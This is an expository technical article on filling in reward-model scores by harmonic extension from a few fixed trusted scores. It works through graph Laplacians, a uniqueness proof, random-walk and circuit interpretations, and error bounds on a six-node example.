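# Trusted raters as boundary conditions: how far a few fixed scores determine a reward model's outputs

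## What does it mean to fix a few scores and let the rest average?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to another model's outputs. Developers use these scores to train language models, which are programs that write text, to produce text closer to what people want. This training requires far more scores than trusted people can supply. One simple proposal for filling in the rest is to hold the trusted scores fixed and let every other score equal the average of the scores around it. Mathematicians call this the Dirichlet problem, and a theorem guarantees that, under mild conditions, each missing score has exactly one possible value, though it doesn't guarantee that the value is a good one.

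Content moderation, the work of deciding whether posts break a platform's rules, illustrates the shortage. Platforms have billions of items to judge. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the labelling process at Meta. Policy makers first label a few hundred representative examples. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. Getting from the first few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones takes several months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

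Developers already use trusted judgements to help judge similar cases. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), human annotators verified a set of "gold" comparisons between pairs of answers. When an unverified pair needed a judgement, a search retrieved the gold pairs most like it, and several language models judged the new pair with those examples in front of them. The whole procedure yielded 26 million curated pairs, and its second, much larger stage involved no human annotation. This method doesn't average scores, but it shares the assumption that a trusted judgement is evidence about similar cases.

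In the classification used by *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the most direct kind of reward model consists of a language model that processes the prompt and the answer, and a small added network that turns the result into one number. (Other kinds write out a verdict in words, or derive a reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to answers.) The human training data usually consist of comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that comparisons determine scores only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 on one prompt need not mean the same as 0.8 on another. A trusted score here is a number on a scale shared across prompts, so giving one requires much more of a rater than a comparison does.

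Training uses the numerical scores, so an ordering of the answers isn't enough. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method the Meta team used, the language model writes several answers to one prompt and each receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Suppose three answers score 0, 0.1 and 1. The mean is about 0.37, so training discourages the middle answer. If the middle answer scored 0.9 instead, the order would be the same, but the mean would be about 0.63 and training would encourage that answer.

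The spacing of scores also affects how quickly a language model learns from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers the language model is likely to give. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount. This bound scales inversely with the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as long. Training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore be slower than training with a less accurate one whose scores are better separated. This bears on any rule that fills in missing scores by averaging, because averaging draws scores together.

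### Scores on a graph

A graph defines which scores count as "the scores around it." A graph is a finite collection of points, called nodes, with edges that join certain pairs of them. It is connected if one can get from any node to any other along edges. Each edge has a non-negative weight that measures how strongly the scores of its two nodes are tied together. The weight between nodes i and j is w(i,j), which is the same in both directions and zero if no edge joins them.

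An *anchor* is a node whose score comes from a trusted source and stays fixed. Every other node is a *free node*, and its score has to be inferred. The scores are graded: real numbers, as opposed to class labels such as "acceptable" or places in a ranking. A score f is *harmonic* at node i if it equals the weighted average of the neighbours' scores:

f(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) f(j) / Σⱼ w(i,j)

The averaging condition applies only at free nodes; an anchor keeps its score regardless of its neighbours' scores. An assignment of scores that matches the anchors and is harmonic at every free node is the *harmonic extension* of the anchor scores. In machine learning, computing it is called Laplace learning or label propagation.

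The graph Laplacian combines all these conditions in one matrix. Let W be the matrix of edge weights, and let D be the matrix with each node's total edge weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is L = D − W. Multiplying L by the list of scores f gives, at node i, the sum Σⱼ w(i,j) (f(i) − f(j)), which adds up the weighted differences between the node's score and its neighbours' scores. That sum is zero exactly when the score at i is harmonic, so the task is to find scores that match the anchors and make Lf zero at every free node.

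A graph of six nodes illustrates this. Anchor A has score 0, anchor B has score 1, and nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 are free. The edges are A-1, 1-2, 1-3, 2-3, 2-4 and 3-B, all of weight 1.

| Free node | Neighbours | Total weight | Harmonic condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 2, 3 | 3 | f(1) = (0 + f(2) + f(3)) / 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | f(2) = (f(1) + f(3) + f(4)) / 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, B | 3 | f(3) = (f(1) + f(2) + 1) / 3 |
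| 4 | 2 | 1 | f(4) = f(2) |

With the nodes in the order A, 1, 2, 3, 4, B, the Laplacian's row for node 2 is 0, −1, 3, −1, −1, 0. Only nodes 1 and 3 are connected to an anchor. Node 4 is connected only to node 2, so the anchors affect its score only through node 2. Each free node's condition includes at least one other unknown score, so none of the free scores can be solved for separately.

### From heated metal to labelled data

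The Dirichlet problem began in physics. *Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) gives a typical case, in which a square metal sheet has a small square cut out of its middle. The inner edge is kept at temperature 0 and the outer edge at temperature 1, and the problem is to find the temperature everywhere in between. The temperature at any point equals the average over any circle centered on that point, provided the circle lies inside the sheet. George Green studied the general problem in 1828. It was later named after Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet, and David Hilbert gave the first rigorous proof that a solution exists in 1900.

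Much of that difficulty comes from the sheet being continuous. On a finite graph the problem reduces to a finite set of linear equations, and Putman's *Harmonic functions on finite graphs* gives one proof of uniqueness and three of existence in four pages. The finite version was also useful to physicists, who could replace the sheet with a grid of points and compute. The method of relaxations, as Doyle and Snell present it, starts from any guess that has the right boundary values, then replaces the value at each interior point in turn with the average of the neighbouring values. One pass is not enough, since each correction upsets points corrected earlier, but repeated passes get closer and closer to the solution. In their example, a grid with five interior points, the values from the eighth and ninth passes agreed to three decimal places.

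In 2003, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty brought the idea to machine learning in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, treating labelled data as the boundary and unlabelled data as the interior. Their motive was that labels are hard to get. They note that labelling a single example of a protein's shape can take expert crystallographers months. In one demonstration, 186 points lie along two spirals, and only two of the points are labelled. The harmonic scores follow the spirals, whereas a rule that copied the nearest label would mislabel some points.

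Zhu and his co-authors used the method for classification, which limits what carries over. Their labels were 0 or 1. They computed a real-valued score for each unlabelled point and, in the simplest version, assigned class 1 to every point that scored above one half. Under that rule, a point that deserves 0.9 but receives 0.6 is still classified correctly. When the score itself is the output, the same result is an error of 0.3, and an error of that size can reverse the direction of training. For example, if an answer that deserves 0.7 is grouped with two that score 0 and 1, it is above the group's mean of about 0.57, so training encourages it. If it is mistakenly scored 0.4, it falls below the new mean of about 0.47, so training discourages it.

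### Similar outputs, or raters who adjust to one another

The equations do not say what the nodes are. Two readings suit reward models, and the averaging assumption means something different in each.

In the first, nodes are outputs and edges join outputs that resemble one another. The six nodes might be six answers to one prompt, with A an answer that the experts rejected and B one to which they gave full marks. The weights have to come from some measure of likeness. Zhu and colleagues describe each item by a list of measurements x and suggest

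w(i,j) = exp( −Σ_d (x(i,d) − x(j,d))² / σ_d² )

where σ_d sets the scale on which differences in measurement d count. With a single measurement and a scale of 1, two items one unit apart get a weight of 0.37 and two items two units apart get 0.02, so likeness fades fast. For text, the measurements could be an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a passage.

On this reading, averaging is a claim about quality, namely that outputs alike in the measured respects deserve similar scores, and that nothing else about an output matters once its neighbours' scores are known. The claim fails, for example, when two proofs differ only in a minus sign that makes one of them invalid. Zhu and his co-authors warned that the weights are often poorly estimated and need not reflect the goal of the classification, so one should not "fully trust" the graph.

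The second reading makes the nodes raters, human or automated, who are all judging the same output. An edge weight measures how much two raters heed each other. A free rater repeatedly looks at the neighbours' scores and moves to their average, while the anchors are raters whose scores stay fixed. This is the method of relaxations with raters in place of grid points. Averaging is now a claim about how raters behave. An observer could check it by watching them, and it could be true even if the score they end up with is wrong. Doyle and Snell support only the arithmetic. Whether real raters behave this way is a question for opinion dynamics, the study of how people influence one another's views.

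In this reading, two raters can influence each other unequally even when the weights are equal. The edge between nodes 2 and 4 has weight 1 in both directions, but rater 4 has no other neighbour and so adopts rater 2's score, while rater 4's score counts for only one third of the average that rater 2 takes.

The anchors also differ between the two readings. Two outputs can score 0 and 1 because one is bad and the other good, but two trusted raters who give the *same* output 0 and 1 contradict each other, and the free raters end up somewhere between them. If both had given it 0.7, every free rater would also have settled at 0.7, because that assignment satisfies all four conditions in the table. Averaging over a graph of raters is therefore informative only when the trusted raters disagree, and it has to be repeated for each new output. The first reading addresses how a few trusted scores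 could fix the scores of many outputs, while the second addresses how far a few raters with fixed scores can determine the scores of a larger group.

### What a neural reward model does instead

A neural reward model computes each score from the text, using a very large number of internal parameters. It stores no list of neighbours and does not literally average their scores. Training on one more trusted score changes parameters that all the other scores share, and ordinary training does not force the model to reproduce the trusted scores exactly. The graph is therefore a model of how a reward model generalises (how scores for some outputs affect the scores it gives to others), and it may be a poor one.

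*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent. It represents possible responses as nodes in a graph with two kinds of edge. One kind joins responses that a human has compared. The other joins responses whose rewards tend to go together across all the reward models that fine-tuning could produce, for instance because the responses are close in meaning. The paper treats a fully trained reward model as approximately equivalent to an ideal reasoner that draws inferences along these edges. It argues that training keeps correcting the model on comparisons it gets wrong, and so stops only when the comparisons are jointly satisfied as far as they can be. This argument makes the equivalence plausible but doesn't prove it. Based on this theory, the researchers also collected comparisons among answers that branch from shared openings, and this design won 65%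 of the time on average against baselines on three language tasks. The result supports using the graph to guide data collection, but it is only indirect evidence that reward models infer along edges.

Qiu and colleagues use Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities on evidence, rather than averaging neighbours, but the two methods are related. Suppose the anchors' scores were known exactly and each edge specified only that two rewards differ by a random error, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The expected score at every free node would then be the weighted average of its neighbours' expected scores, which is the probabilistic basis that Zhu and his co-authors gave their method. The comparison edges in Qiu and colleagues' model have a different error distribution and are centred on the difference that the human reported. Neighbour averaging looks like a simpler method related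 to theirs, though this is an inference from comparing the two papers.

Some systems do pass rewards along an explicit graph. *MemReward* (2026) does this with true labels for only 20% of its training queries, but it trains a network to learn how the rewards should spread rather than using a fixed averaging rule.

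## Why do the fixed scores settle all the others?

The method relies on a theorem about finite graphs with at least one anchor. If every free node has a path to an anchor along edges of positive weight, then exactly one assignment of scores matches the anchors and is harmonic at every free node. Putman states the theorem for connected graphs whose edges all count equally, but the proof carries over to unequal weights almost unchanged. The proof starts with uniqueness, that at most one such assignment exists, because existence follows from it.

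### There cannot be two answers

Suppose two assignments, f and g, both match the anchors and are harmonic at every free node. Let h = f − g. Then h is 0 at every anchor, and it is harmonic at every free node because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences.

Suppose that h is positive somewhere, and let M be its largest value. Since h is 0 at the anchors, M occurs at some free node i. The value at i is a weighted average of its neighbours' values, none of which exceeds M, so the average can equal M only if every neighbour has the value M. The same reasoning applies to each free neighbour, and so on along a path from i to an anchor. That anchor would then have the value M, but its value is 0. So h is not positive anywhere. The same argument applied to the smallest value shows that h is not negative anywhere, so f and g are equal at every node.

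The underlying fact is the maximum principle, which states that a harmonic assignment takes its largest and smallest values at the anchors. The proof in course notes from the University of Washington also follows a path, which shows where the theorem's condition is needed. Without a path from i to an anchor, the chain of equal values never leads to a contradiction.

### Solving for the scores

Each free node contributes one unknown score and one linear equation, so k free nodes give k equations in k unknowns. Such a system has a solution for every choice of constants if it has only the all-zero solution when the constants are all zero. The constants come from the anchors' scores. If those are all zero, the all-zero assignment is the only solution, by the uniqueness argument. A solution therefore exists whatever scores the anchors have.

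To write it down, let f_l be the list of anchor scores and f_u the list of free scores (the letters stand for "labelled" and "unlabelled"). W_uu contains the edge weights among free nodes and W_ul the weights between free nodes and anchors. D_uu has the free nodes' total weights on its diagonal, including the weight of their edges to anchors. The harmonic conditions are then D_uu f_u = W_uu f_u + W_ul f_l, which rearranges to the formula that Zhu and colleagues used:

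f_u = (D_uu − W_uu)^(-1) W_ul f_l

The matrix D_uu − W_uu is the graph Laplacian with the anchors' rows and columns deleted.

For the six-node graph, where A has score 0 and B has score 1, the equations are:

| Row for node | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | Constant from the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

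Row 4 gives f(4) = f(2). Putting that into row 2 gives f(1) + f(3) = 2f(2). Adding rows 1 and 3 gives 2(f(1) + f(3)) = 2f(2) + 1, so 4f(2) = 2f(2) + 1 and f(2) = 1/2. Then f(1) + f(3) = 1, and row 1 gives f(1) = 3/8. The four free scores are, in order, 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 and 1/2.

Solving for the scores exactly takes a lot of computation on large graphs. *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2006) gives the general requirement as on the order of kn² operations for n points with k neighbours each, rising to n³ when most pairs of points share an edge. Storage is also a problem because the inverse of a matrix of mostly zeros usually has few zeros, so for a million outputs it would have about a trillion entries. Large applications therefore tend to use repeated averaging.

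### Repeated averaging from any start

In the following table, every free node starts at 0. In each round, each of the four free nodes takes the average of its neighbours' scores from the previous round.

| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.407 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.218 | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.222 |
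| 10 | 0.309 | 0.402 | 0.559 | 0.381 |
| 20 | 0.364 | 0.483 | 0.614 | 0.480 |
| Exact solution | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.500 |

B's score affects node 3 in the first round, nodes 1 and 2 in the second, and node 4 in the third. After that, each round leaves about 84% of the previous round's error, and after 40 rounds every score is within 0.001 of the solution. If the free nodes start at 1 instead, the scores fall towards the same four values. Node 2, for instance, is at 0.517 after 20 rounds.

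A random walk explains why the starting scores don't matter. The walk begins at a free node and moves at each step to a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to the weight of the edge, until it reaches an anchor and stops. The error at a node is its current score minus its exact score. Anchors always have error 0, and each round replaces the error at a free node with the weighted average of its neighbours' errors. After t rounds, the error at node i is therefore the expected starting error at the node a walk from i reaches after t steps, counting 0 if the walk has stopped. In absolute value, it is at most the largest starting error multiplied by the probability that the walk is still going.

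That chance shrinks to zero if every free node has a path to an anchor. In the six-node graph, a walk from any free node has at least a 2/9 chance of reaching an anchor within three steps. The chance that it has not reached one after 30 steps is therefore at most (7/9)^10, or about 8%, and it keeps falling geometrically.

Zhu's *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (2005) gives a shorter proof that requires every free node to have some chance of stepping straight to an anchor. That condition holds in the graph Zhu assumes at that point, where every pair of nodes shares an edge. It fails for nodes 2 and 4 here, and it would fail for most nodes in any large graph with few edges and few anchors. *Boundary value problems in consensus networks* (Leshem, Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2014) proves convergence under the weaker condition that every free node can eventually be influenced by an anchor.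 The averaging weights in that proof needn't be symmetric, and a node may include its own previous score in the average.

The averaging can take many rounds. In *DynLP*, Shovan, Khanda and colleagues (2026) tested a program that revisits only the nodes whose neighbours' scores have recently changed, with 1% of nodes as anchors. A graph of 50,000 film reviews took 126 rounds and 0.9 seconds on one graphics processor, while a random graph of 50 million nodes took 34,273 rounds and 82 seconds. The number of steps also depends on the updating rule. *Convergence rate of ℓ^p-relaxation on a graph to a p-harmonic function* (2025) suggests that updating all free nodes at once should take fewer steps than updating one at random, by a factor roughly equal to the number of free nodes, though each step involves correspondingly more work.

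Programs like DynLP stop when no score changes by more than a chosen threshold in a round, and Shovan and his co-authors tried thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The remaining error can be much larger than the latest change. It is about five times as large in the six-node graph, and would be about a thousand times as large if 99.9% of the error remained after each round. Graded scores therefore need a much stricter threshold than class labels do.

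### Energy, voltages and random walks

The harmonic extension also solves three problems that look different, and each problem makes some property of the scores easier to see.

**Least energy.** The Dirichlet energy of an assignment adds up the squared differences across all edges, multiplied by their weights:

E(f) = Σ w(i,j) (f(i) − f(j))², with each edge counted once

The harmonic extension has the least energy of all assignments that match the anchors. If a node has total weight d and a free score x, and its neighbours' scores average m, then the terms of the energy that involve x add up to d(x − m)² plus a constant. Moving the score to m lowers the energy by d(x − m)², so an assignment can have the least energy only if every free score equals its neighbours' average. Doyle and Snell set this as an exercise in proving that the method of relaxations converges from any initial guess.

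In the example, the harmonic scores have energy 3/8. Giving every free node a score of 1/2 has energy 1/2. Copying the nearer anchor, with node 1 at 0, node 3 at 1 and the other two at 1/2, has energy 3/2, because nodes 1 and 3 share an edge and their scores differ by 1. The harmonic scores spread the difference between A and B over several edges, since one large difference, when squared, adds more energy than several small ones with the same total. *The Monge–Ampère equation on graphs* (2026) treats this energy problem and harmonic extension as equivalent, and calls the approach "by now classical" for extending a few labels over a graph.

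**Voltages.** The graph can be treated as an electrical circuit. Each edge is a resistor whose conductance (the reciprocal of its resistance) is the edge weight, and batteries hold each anchor at a voltage equal to its score. By Ohm's law, the current from i to j is w(i,j) (v(i) − v(j)). By Kirchhoff's law, the currents out of a free node add up to zero, which is the harmonic condition again. The voltages at the free nodes are therefore the missing scores.

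With A at 0 volts and B at 1 volt, a current of 3/8 flows from B into node 3. From there, 1/4 flows directly to node 1 and 1/8 gets there through node 2, and all of it leaves through A. Node 4 is a dead end, so no current flows to it and it has the same voltage as node 2. The circuit gives off heat at a rate of 3/8, which equals the Dirichlet energy. The true voltages minimise this quantity, a principle whose discovery Doyle and Snell credit to William Thomson rather than Dirichlet.

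**The first anchor on a random walk.** The harmonic score at node i is the expected score of the anchor where the walk described above stops if it starts at i. A walk from a free node first steps to a neighbour and then continues as if it had started there, so the expected score at a free node is the weighted average of its neighbours' expected scores. A walk that starts at an anchor stops immediately, so the expected score there is the anchor's own score. These conditions define the harmonic extension, and because only one set of scores satisfies them, the expected scores must equal the harmonic scores.

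Simulated walks can estimate one output's score without computing the others, but an accurate estimate takes many walks. Doyle and Snell calculated that when the anchors' scores are all 0 or 1, an estimate needs about 10,000 walks to have a 95% chance of being within 0.01 of the exact score.

The energy and voltage pictures need symmetric weights, so they can fail when raters influence each other unequally. Doyle and Snell show that a random walk corresponds to a resistor network only if it is reversible, which implies that the walk is equally likely to go round any loop of nodes in either direction. Three raters break this rule if the first pays attention mainly to the second, the second mainly to the third, and the third mainly to the first. The random-walk picture and the convergence theorem of Leshem and colleagues still hold for them, provided that a chain of raters, each heeding the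 next, leads from every free rater to an anchor.

### How much each anchor counts

The *anchor influence* of anchor a on free node i, written H(i,a), is the chance that a walk from i meets a before any other anchor. The expected payment is then

f(i) = Σₐ H(i,a) f(a)

The walk is certain to reach an anchor eventually, so the influences on each free node add up to 1. Every free score is therefore a weighted average of the anchors' scores, even for nodes far from any anchor.

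| Free node | Influence of A | Influence of B | Score if A = 0 and B = 1 | Score if A = 0.2 and B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.40 |

The matrix formula gives the same influences. A walk starting at node 1 visits that node an expected 15/8 times, counting the start, before it stops. On each visit it has a 1/3 chance of stepping to A, which it can reach only from node 1, so A's influence on node 1 is 15/8 × 1/3 = 5/8. The walk visits node 3 an expected 9/8 times, with a 1/3 chance of stepping to B each time, so B's influence on node 1 is 9/8 × 1/3 = 3/8.

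Because the formula is a weighted sum, the effects of the anchors add up, a property called superposition. Setting one anchor's score to 1 and all the others to 0, then solving for the free scores, gives that anchor's influence. Repeating this for each anchor makes it possible to calculate the free scores for any set of anchor scores without solving the equations again. For example, if the experts correct B from 1 to 0.6 and leave A at 0, node 3 falls by 5/8 of 0.4, from 0.625 to 0.375, while node 1 falls by only 0.15.

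Superposition also means that the choice of scale matters little. If we double every anchor score and add 3, every free score also doubles and increases by 3. This would not affect training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, because it standardises the scores within each group.

### What the anchors can and cannot set

Each free score is an average, so it cannot lie outside the range of the anchors' scores. Zhu and colleagues point out that, with anchors at 0 and 1 on a connected graph, every free score lies strictly between the two unless the scores are all the same. This seriously restricts a reward model. If the best answer the experts have scored received 0.8, a better answer they haven't seen cannot receive more. For the scores to cover the full range of quality, the trusted raters have to find and score the best and worst answers themselves.

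A connected graph with only one anchor gets the same score everywhere, because every walk stops at that anchor. The same happens when several anchors all have the same score, as Leshem and colleagues also prove. A single trusted score therefore can't be used to rank the other outputs. An anchor can also keep some nodes from affecting the scores of others. If the experts gave answer 2 in the six-node graph a score of 0.9, answer 4 would also receive exactly 0.9, whatever the scores of A and B, because every walk from node 4 would stop at node 2.

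If part of the graph has no path to any anchor, the scores there are not determined. Giving every item in that part the same score satisfies all the conditions, whatever the score is, and the matrix in the formula has no inverse. This can easily happen. Zhu found that graphs joining each item to only a few of its nearest neighbours tend to work well, but warned that such graphs may split into separate pieces.

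Averaging can still produce scores, which hides the problem. In *Convergence rate of ℓ^p-energy minimization on graphs*, Amir, Nazarov and Peres (2025) describe the case where no nodes are fixed and randomly chosen nodes update one at a time. The scores converge to a common value, but that value comes from the starting scores, not from any trusted rating. If all nodes update at once, the scores may never converge. For example, two raters who start at 0 and 1 and copy each other will swap scores forever.

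Bengio and colleagues avoid the undetermined case by adding a small penalty on large scores, which sets every score in an unanchored piece to 0. Their labels are −1 and 1, so 0 is neutral. On a reward scale where 0 means worthless, the same penalty would give the lowest possible score to outputs the method has no information about. Checking first that every piece of the graph contains an anchor would avoid this problem.

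The last restriction is on the pattern of scores. With m anchors, every list of scores the method can produce is a weighted sum of m fixed lists, one for each anchor, so the possible lists form an m-dimensional family. With 100 anchors among a million outputs, the experts choose 100 scores, and the graph determines how those combine to give the other 999,900. Bengio and colleagues observe of a closely related formula that the way labels spread is "entirely determined by the graph structure".

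In the six-node graph, whatever scores A and B have, the free scores of answers 2 and 4 are equal, and answer 2's score is halfway between those of answers 1 and 3. Suppose the experts, had they read all the answers, would have given 0.2 to answer 1, 0.9 to answer 2 and 0.4 to answer 3. No scores for A and B can produce that result, which would require another anchor or different edge weights.

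## When are the settled scores right, and where should the anchors go?

The theorem holds for every connected graph, even one with random edges, so it isn't evidence that the scores are correct. An output's true score is the one trusted raters would give it if they had time to judge every output. The harmonic extension matches the true scores only if every free node's true score is the average of its neighbours' true scores. That will rarely hold exactly, and small violations can add up to large errors.

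### An exact formula for the error

Write f* for the true scores and f for the harmonic extension, and suppose the anchors' scores are correct. At a free node i, the *local departure* r(i) is the amount by which the true score exceeds the average of its neighbours' true scores:

r(i) = f*(i) − Σⱼ w(i,j) f*(j) / d(i)

where d(i) is the node's total edge weight. Multiplying r(i) by d(i) gives (Lf*)(i), the Laplacian of the true scores at i.

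The error e = f* − f is 0 at every anchor. At the free nodes Lf is 0, so Le equals Lf*. Let L_uu stand for D_uu − W_uu, the matrix from the formula for the free scores. Then L_uu e_u = (Lf*)_u, and therefore

e_u = L_uu^(-1) (Lf*)_u

The random walk leads to the same result and makes it easier to interpret. When a walk stands at free node j, the expected true score of the next node is the neighbours' average, which is f*(j) − r(j). Each visit to j therefore lowers the expected true score by r(j). A walk from i begins at f*(i) and ends at an anchor whose expected score is f(i), so the difference between the two is the sum of the departures along the way:

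f*(i) − f(i) = Σⱼ N(i,j) r(j)

Here N(i,j) is the expected number of visits to j before a walk from i reaches an anchor, counting the start. It equals d(j) times the (i,j) entry of L_uu^(-1). Summing N(i,j) over all free nodes j gives the *hitting time* of i, the expected number of steps before the walk reaches any anchor. The error at a node is therefore at most its hitting time multiplied by the largest local departure.

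In the six-node graph, with A and B as anchors, the numbers are:

| Start | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 | Visits to 4 | Hitting time | Largest possible error if no departure exceeds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.40 |

These limits can be reached. With A at 0 and B at 1, suppose the true scores of answers 1 to 4 are 0.625, 0.85, 0.875 and 0.9. Each is exactly 0.05 above the average of its neighbours' true scores. An expert who compared any answer with its neighbours would find the averaging assumption nearly right, yet the extension gives answer 4 a score of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

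Errors this large occur only when the departures all have the same sign. If the departures are independent, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, they partly cancel, and the error at node 4 has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A systematic bias is more dangerous. It would arise, for instance, if the only anchors were poor answers and the free outputs were therefore consistently a little better than the averages of their neighbours.

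Distance also gives a bound on the error. If moving one unit of distance changes the true score by at most K, the error at a node is at most K times the average distance from that node to the anchor where its walk stops. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, apply this idea to graphs whose nodes are random points, with edges between nearby points. When anchors are scattered densely enough, a walk very probably meets one within a distance of order ε/√β, where ε is the length scale of the edges and β is the label rate, the fraction of nodes that are anchors. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.04, that distance is of order 0.05, so the extension averages only nearby anchors. The result guarantees agreement with a smooth true score only in the region where the anchors lie. Outside that region, the scores approach the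 solution of a continuous averaging equation, which may differ from the true quality.

### What the graph has to get right

The errors depend on how the edges were chosen, because the same true scores can have small departures on one graph and large ones on another. A good graph joins outputs of similar quality, but outputs can be alike in subject, length or tone without being equally good.

A calculation in *Resurrecting Label Propagation for Graphs with Heterophily and Label Noise* (2023) shows how the accuracy of averaged scores depends on how often neighbours share a true label. Labels are 0 or 1, and p is the chance that a neighbour has the same true label as the item. If the neighbours' labels are free of errors, averaging them gives an item whose true label is 0 an expected score of 1 − p. At p = 0.9 that score is 0.1. At p = 0.6 it is 0.4, which is still below a classifier's threshold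 of 0.5 but is a poor graded score. At p = 0.5 all items have an expected score of 0.5, and at lower p, items whose true label is 0 have higher expected scores than items whose true label is 1.

Mistakes in the edge weights have the same effect as local departures. Suppose the true scores are harmonic on some ideal graph, but the graph in use puts 5% of each node's averaging weight on the wrong neighbours. If all scores are between 0 and 1, each departure is at most 0.05, so the error at node 4 could again reach 0.4. Boudourides (2026), in *Friedkin-Johnsen Social Influence Dynamics on Networks*, proves a more general bound for a model of social influence. For changes in the weights among free nodes, that bound multiplies the size of the change by the sizes of two inverse matrices, one for each version of the network. The error formula needs only one of these matrices, so it gives a tighter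 bound.

Outputs that differ in quality from everything around them are the hardest case. Suppose the true scores of answers 1 to 4 are 0.375, 0.9, 0.625 and 0.5. The extension scores answers 1, 3 and 4 correctly but gives answer 2 only 0.5. The computed scores can't reveal this error because they depend only on the anchors and the edges.

If the experts then read answer 2 and correctly score it 0.9, the other answers' scores become less accurate. Adding an anchor at node k changes the score at each free node i by the correction at k multiplied by the chance that a walk from i reaches k before any older anchor. The correction here is 0.4, so the scores of answers 1 and 3 rise by 0.2 and the score of answer 4 rises by 0.4. The sum of squared errors rises from 0.16 to 0.24. A correct trusted score can therefore reduce accuracy elsewhere when the output it applies to differs in quality from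 its neighbours.

A subtly bad output causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example of a valid proof and a copy with one wrong sign, suppose the edge between them carries nine tenths of the copy's total weight. If neither proof is an anchor, their scores can differ by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their true scores are 1 and 0, so at least one computed score is wrong by 0.45 or more. If the valid proof is an anchor with a score of 1, the invalid copy gets at least 0.9. Adding anchors elsewhere cannot fix this. Either the copy itself needs a trusted score, or the measure of likeness needs to respond to the error.

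### Checking and correcting the graph

Developers can look for such failures by hiding one anchor at a time, computing its score from the others and comparing the result with the trusted score. Hiding an anchor lengthens the walks near it, so this test somewhat exaggerates the error, but large and consistent misses are a sign of a bad graph. The test works best if the experts chose some of the anchors at random, because anchors picked for being typical will make the graph look better than it is.

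Zhu and colleagues warned against fully trusting the graph, and one of the improvements they suggest is to learn how much each measurement should count in the edge weights. They adjust the scales σ_d to bring the scores of unlabelled items as close to 0 or 1 as possible, on the grounds that a good graph should give confident classifications. This criterion doesn't suit graded scores, because 0.5 can be the correct score for a mediocre answer, and the procedure would push it towards 0 or 1. It would be better to adjust the scales to minimise prediction error on hidden anchors.

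They also found that thresholding the harmonic scores often put far too many items in one class, so they rescaled the scores to match the known class proportions. Graded scores could similarly be adjusted to match an average that experts estimated from a random sample. That would correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but it would leave most errors in how items score relative to each other.

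A second source of scores is a more powerful addition. Zhu and colleagues attach to each free node an extra node labelled with a separate classifier's prediction. At every step, the walk moves to the current node's extra node with a small probability η and stops there. For reward models, the prediction could come from an ordinary neural reward model. With η = 0.1, a walk lasts at most ten steps on average, however far away the anchors are. The error is then at most nine times the largest local departure plus the largest error of the separate predictor. The second source helps when hitting times are long and the predictor is reasonably good, though any error the predictor makes everywhere will partly carry over to the combined scores.

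The same equation describes raters who keep some of their own first impression. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence, each person has a susceptibility s, and their new opinion is s times the average of their neighbours' opinions plus 1 − s times their own initial opinion. Anchors have s = 0. Boudourides treats the model as a boundary-value problem and measures how much of each free person's final opinion comes from the anchors. If all the free raters in the six-node graph have s = 0.9, so that each gives 10% weight to their first impression, the anchors account for about 66% of the final scores of raters 1 and 3, 54% for rater 2 and 49% for rater 4. The rest of each score comes from the free raters' first impressions.

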